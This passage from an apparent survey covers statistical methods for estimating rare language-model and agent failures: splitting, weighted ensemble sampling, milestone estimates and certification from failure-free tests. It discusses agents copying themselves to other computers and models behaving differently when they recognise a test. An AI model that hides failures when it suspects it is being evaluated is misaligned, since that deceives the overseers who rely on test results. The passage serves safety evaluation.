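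Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer QLD because it tends to overestimate the risk, and a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. But QLD isn't designed to overestimate, and nothing guarantees that it will do so on another model.

Errors in the reference values for the rarest tokens also affect the comparison. When the researchers left out tokens that appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times in the reference prompts, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD with α = 1.5. It still did better on all three models for tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times, which have probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million. Splitting has therefore produced useful estimates for very rare outputs, but only for single tokens in models with one to four layers.

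### Splitting on partial answers

A tester can also copy a partly written answer and continue each copy separately, as in the robot example. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a method of this kind from molecular simulation. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers to one prompt, each with a weight, and repeats four steps:

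1. Continue every partial answer to the next checkpoint with the original model.
2. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
3. Decide how many partial answers each group will have in the next round. The researchers gave every group about the same number.
4. Fill those places with random draws from the group, choosing each partial answer in proportion to its weight, and share the group's total weight equally among the draws.

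Once the answers are complete, the estimate is the total weight of those that fail.

Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers with a weight of 0.001 each, and 20 of them look hostile. The method draws 500 copies from the hostile group and 500 from the other 980. Each hostile copy then has a weight of 0.02/500, or 0.00004, and each of the others has a weight of 0.98/500, or 0.00196. If 25 of the hostile copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.001. A single failure among the others would add 0.00196 and nearly triple the estimate.

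The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups. If a group has total weight W and gets n places, a partial answer with weight w in that group fills an average of n · w/W of them. Each place has weight W/n, so the partial answer's average total weight is still w.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. They counted a story as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. For one opening, about a girl who finds an old cabinet, naive sampling of a million stories gave a failure probability of 1.24 in 100,000. This reference value is based on only 13 failures, so its relative error is about 28%.

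The researchers compared several ways of grouping the unfinished stories. The simplest used the classifier's score for the text so far. The others began by grouping stories with similar internal activations and switched to the classifier at the eighth checkpoint. Each of the 40 runs used 14,336 stories. The last column shows how many stories from naive sampling would give the same precision as one story from the method.

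| Grouping | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Naive stories per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from all tokens, then classifier | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Activations from the latest token in two layers, then classifier | 1.25 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Activations from the latest token in one layer, then classifier | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Classifier throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
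| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |

With the best of these settings, a relative error of 10% would take about 3.7 million stories, compared with 8 million for naive sampling. Using the classifier throughout is worse than naive sampling. Even with the best setting, the standard deviation of a single run is 1.6 times the true probability. The best average estimates are within 5% of the reference value, but some of that agreement is luck, because even an average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%.

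The researchers also tested requests that safety training should make a model refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's failure rates ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so we learn little about rare failures from these tests. The table compares the version that starts with activations against the results expected from naive sampling from the same 1,024 answers.

| Kind of request | Share of naive answers that fail | Share of the method's answers that fail | Standard deviation, naive | Standard deviation, method |
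|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.50 points | 0.52 points |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 2.3% | 0.60 points | 0.76 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.61% | 0.16 points | 0.07 points |

The method is no more precise than naive sampling on the first two kinds of request, and it produces fewer failures for hate or harassment. It helps on the third kind, where failures are rarest. These standard deviations are rough because there were only five runs for each request.

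One advantage is that the tester can reuse the answers if the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures more than six times as common. Their estimates with activations stayed within about 2% of the new reference value. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' steering method were 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure.

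### Why is text harder to score?

An image classifier gives a complete answer for every noisy input, and the margin shows how far that answer is from changing, but a partial answer has no outcome yet. Liu and colleagues point out that their classifier measures how toxic a story already is, while splitting requires an estimate of how likely it is to become toxic. Early on, stories that will end very differently can look equally harmless.

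A simple calculation shows how good the score has to be. Suppose the tester stops every answer once, puts the top-scoring tenth in one group and the rest in another, and gives each group half of the continuations. Let s be the share of eventual failures that come from the top tenth. If failures are rare and each group's answers are equally likely to fail, the gain over naive sampling is

1/(0.2s + 1.8(1 − s))

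| Share of eventual failures in the top tenth | Gain over naive sampling |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 times |
| 90% | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 1 (no gain) |
| 10% (the score is useless) | 0.6 times |

Even an informative score, one that places half of all eventual failures in the top tenth, does no better than naive sampling here. The other half fall in the remaining nine tenths, which get fewer continuations than they would under naive sampling, so each of those failures counts for more and makes the estimate noisier. Scoring at several checkpoints can multiply the gain from useful scores or the loss from useless ones, which is probably why random grouping did so badly.

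Prompts pose a different difficulty because they change in jumps. A small change to an image usually changes the margin a little, but a small change to RARETRAP's random numbers either leaves the prompt unchanged or replaces at least one token, which can change the whole answer. Many cases also have tied scores, because different sets of numbers can produce the same prompt and different prompts can get answers of the same length.

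Eshra and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Qwen3-14B with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200. The first two levels were both 275 tokens. For the level to stay at 275, about nine tenths of the second population must have had answers of exactly that length. Their formula multiplies the estimate by 0.1 at every completed level, even one that makes no progress, so this stall would make the result ten times too low. They gave no estimate for that run. Webb and colleagues' version multiplies by the fraction of cases that survive, which would prevent the error but not the stall.

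An existing method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, trains a function to approximate the ideal score for unfinished text, which is the chance that the finished answer will fail. In Liu and colleagues' story test, the spread of its estimates suggests that it would need about twice as many samples as naive sampling to be equally precise. On the request about illegal goods, it found no failures in any of the five runs, although naive sampling would produce two or three in 1,024 answers.

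## Can the same methods measure language model agents that carry out long tasks?

A language model agent works on a task over many steps, using tools to run programs, edit files or contact outside services. Like the simulated humanoid, it can fail at any step, and a tester can estimate its failure rate by running it many times. But these runs are expensive and can take hours, whereas a humanoid episode took about 2.5 seconds. If each run costs $1 and one in 10,000 ends in failure, measuring that rate to within 10% costs about $1 million.

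The methods that reduce the number of runs are also harder to apply, because many agent failures have no natural score for how close a run is to failing. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combined tool calls delete important data. There may be no sign of how close the agent is to this failure until the last call, and ordinary runs contain too few failures to train a score.

### Saving and restoring an agent

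Trajectory splitting, as in the example of the robot with the tray of glasses, requires the tester to save a run partway through and continue it several times. This is routine in a simulator. For example, whenever a run reaches a new level, the method in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) stores everything the simulator needs to restart from there.

An agent's state is spread across its conversation, the files on its computer and the memory of its running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* why files and memory must be restored together. If the tester restores only the files, a running program may still hold data in memory that no longer exists on disk, while restoring only the memory will leave the program working on files that have changed since the memory was saved.

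DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It restores an agent in about 2 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 to 14 seconds for the other methods the researchers tried. It can also make up to 64 copies of a running agent, taking at most about 5 milliseconds per copy. Dong and colleagues built it to help agents search for solutions and to speed up training, but splitting needs the same operations. On software repair tasks, saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of the total time, so almost all the remaining time goes to running the model and its tools.

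No such system can undo what an agent has done elsewhere. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent send money through a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a point just before the payment. The agent made up a new reference number, so the bank treated the request as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore, and the agent never paid twice in ten runs without one.

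A restored agent acts differently each time, which is useful for splitting, but restoring the agent does not undo its effects on outside services. If a tester continues 20 times from a state saved before a payment, the last continuation may start with a bank account that the other 19 have emptied. The tester therefore has to replace outside services with simulated ones and restore those too.

### Milestones

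When no score exists, a tester can divide the task into stages by hand. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 to test whether agents could complete dangerous tasks, such as setting up their own infrastructure. Completing the task is the failure in such a test. If the agent has to pass n milestones in order, then

p = P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · … · P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where Mᵢ means that the agent has passed milestone i. This is the product from multilevel splitting with milestones as the levels. The important difference lies in where each stage begins. In trajectory splitting, a stage begins from states that earlier runs actually reached. Phuong and colleagues instead started each stage from a standard state, with the earlier stages already completed by a person.

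Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to another computer. It has to find a password, log in and install the copy. It finds a password in 20% of runs. One password in five belongs to an administrator, which gives the agent a 50% chance of passing each later stage. With an ordinary user's password, each of those chances is only 5%. The true probability of completing the task is

0.2 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 1.04%

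The table shows what the tester would find with unlimited runs at each stage.

| Starting point for the later stages | Log in | Install | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| States saved from runs that passed the previous stage | 14% | 37% | 1.04% |
| Always an administrator's password | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Always an ordinary user's password | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| A new random password from stage one at each stage | 14% | 14% | 0.39% |

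Only the saved states give the right answer. Among the runs that log in, 71% have an administrator's password, so they are much more likely to pass the last stage than a typical run that found a password. The last row uses realistic passwords but does not preserve this connection between the stages.

Using standard states causes no problem when every successful run passes through the same states. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. With a fixed strategy, the correct position before each move is known in advance, so the researchers could estimate the success rate per step from a random sample of steps.

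### How accurate were milestone estimates?

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared milestone estimates with complete runs on ten tasks. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and the tasks involved running code and solving logic or maths problems. The researchers ran each task from start to finish 100 times. They also ran each milestone 100 times, starting from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous milestone.

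They judged the complete runs by two rules. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under the other, only the final answer had to be right. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Complete runs, strict rule | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
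| Marathon pace | 18% (23%) | 20% | 25% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict rule, the measured rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven, and the milestone estimate was too low each time. Two of the seven missed by less than 2 percentage points, which chance could explain with 100 runs, but it could not explain the larger gaps. Agents often reached the right answer while skipping milestones or completing them in a different order. The milestone product leaves out those routes, so it underestimates the risk when any route to the harmful result counts.

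The one miss under the strict rule was on the agent script task, and it resembles the password example. Few runs passed the first milestone, and those that did had produced poor work, which made the second milestone harder. When the researchers restarted from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate of 1% rests on a single success, so we can't tell which estimate was closer.

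Højmark and colleagues also examined a method in which a human expert picks the first useful action from a ranked list of the model's suggestions. Choosing suggestion number i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor serves as an importance weight, but it is at most 1/2 even when every suggestion would have worked. On "double then double", which has eight trivial steps, the method estimated a rate of 0.4%, about (1/2)^8, while the true rate was 96%.

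They recommended trying established rare-event methods, including weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues later applied within single answers. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) runs a weighted population of agents in parallel to imitate a better agent, but does not estimate failure rates. Another follow-up, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), found that models solved substantially more maths problems when given correct answers to the intermediate steps, although this helped stronger models less. The result is more evidence that a prepared state can change the rate a tester is trying to measure.

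### What can a test without failures certify?

The agent may fail every run at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call this record a clean sheet and ask what it proves about an agent that keeps trying. In their model, the agent must pass k milestones in order, with at most B attempts in total. Each attempt is at a single milestone, and a failed attempt sends the agent back to its last checkpoint.

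Their main theorem limits the chance that the agent finishes:

P(finish within B attempts) ≤ (number of possible placements) × p₁p₂…p_k

Here pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i in one attempt, and a placement is one way to arrange the necessary successes among the B attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, so there are only B − k + 1 placements. If the agent keeps all its progress, the successes can fall on any k of the B attempts. With four milestones and 169 attempts, there are 166 placements if the agent restarts after each failure and about 33 million if it keeps its progress.

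Phuong and colleagues reported one task with four milestones, where two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. If every milestone had a success rate above 8.8%, the probability of a model failing all 40 attempts would be below 1 in 40. At 97.5% confidence, the product of the four rates is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or 6 in 100,000, which gives at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 166 attempts. The table shows how many attempts other results with no successes would allow at the same confidence and risk.

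| Failed tests at each of four milestones | Attempts allowed if each failure sends the agent back to the start | Attempts allowed if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

An agent that passed each milestone 8.8% of the time and kept its progress would have a more than 99.9% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. So the same test record can support a claim of 1% risk or be compatible with near-certain failure, depending on whether a failed attempt erases the agent's progress. Certifying a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failed tests if each failure erased all progress, and 16 million if the agent kept it.

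The theorem allows the agent to adapt and remember, but it relies on strong assumptions. The agent must be unable to skip a milestone or find another route, and every attempt must count toward B. The chance of passing the next milestone must also never exceed the rate in the tests, whatever has happened so far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the tests cannot show whether this holds in use.

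A shared cause of success at different milestones is enough to violate the last assumption. Suppose one network in 100 has no access controls, so every attempt on it succeeds, while every attempt on other networks fails. Tests on randomly chosen networks would give a 1% success rate at each of two milestones, and multiplying the two rates would give 1 in 10,000. But an agent on an open network passes both milestones, so the true probability is 1 in 100. With this kind of dependence, 40 failed tests would show only that at most 8.8% of networks were open, a limit more than a thousand times higher than 6 in 100,000.

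A tester can make the assumption safer by preparing states that are as favourable to the agent as any it could plausibly reach, such as by giving it the administrator's password. In the earlier example, this made the estimate about five times too high, which is the safer direction of error for an upper limit. This approach would still miss an agent that needed no password.

### When the agent recognises a test

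The humanoid could not tell a test from ordinary use, but a language model can detect clues such as a fake bank or implausibly tidy files. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs it treats as real and never fails in runs it treats as tests. If it treats 90% of test runs as tests and all real use as real, the tests will show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in real use. More runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

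Tests can also overestimate the failure rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose corresponding authors work for the UK government, points out that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activations. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model goes along with requests when it believes it is observed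 and how often it does so when it believes it is not.

A gap of that size is reassuring for common behaviour but not for rare failures. If a model fails once in a million test runs, a gap of half a percentage point would mean it fails about 5,000 times as often in real use.

Developers can look for the problem by comparing how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for a new language model, with another model as the judge. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak test, so Beam's behaviour on that test is a less reliable guide to real use. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Discarding the runs in which an agent mentions a test would therefore remove only part of the bias, and would also change the mix of situations in the sample.

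Better tests give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. A tester can start from saved real sessions, with private data removed, and use simulated services that remember earlier actions and return realistic errors. Guided search needs extra care because the unusual situations it favours may also look the most artificial. The tester can compare how often the agent mentions being tested in the runs the search selects and in ordinary runs. If the rate rises as the search gets closer to failure, the estimate may depend on how the agent behaves when it suspects a test.
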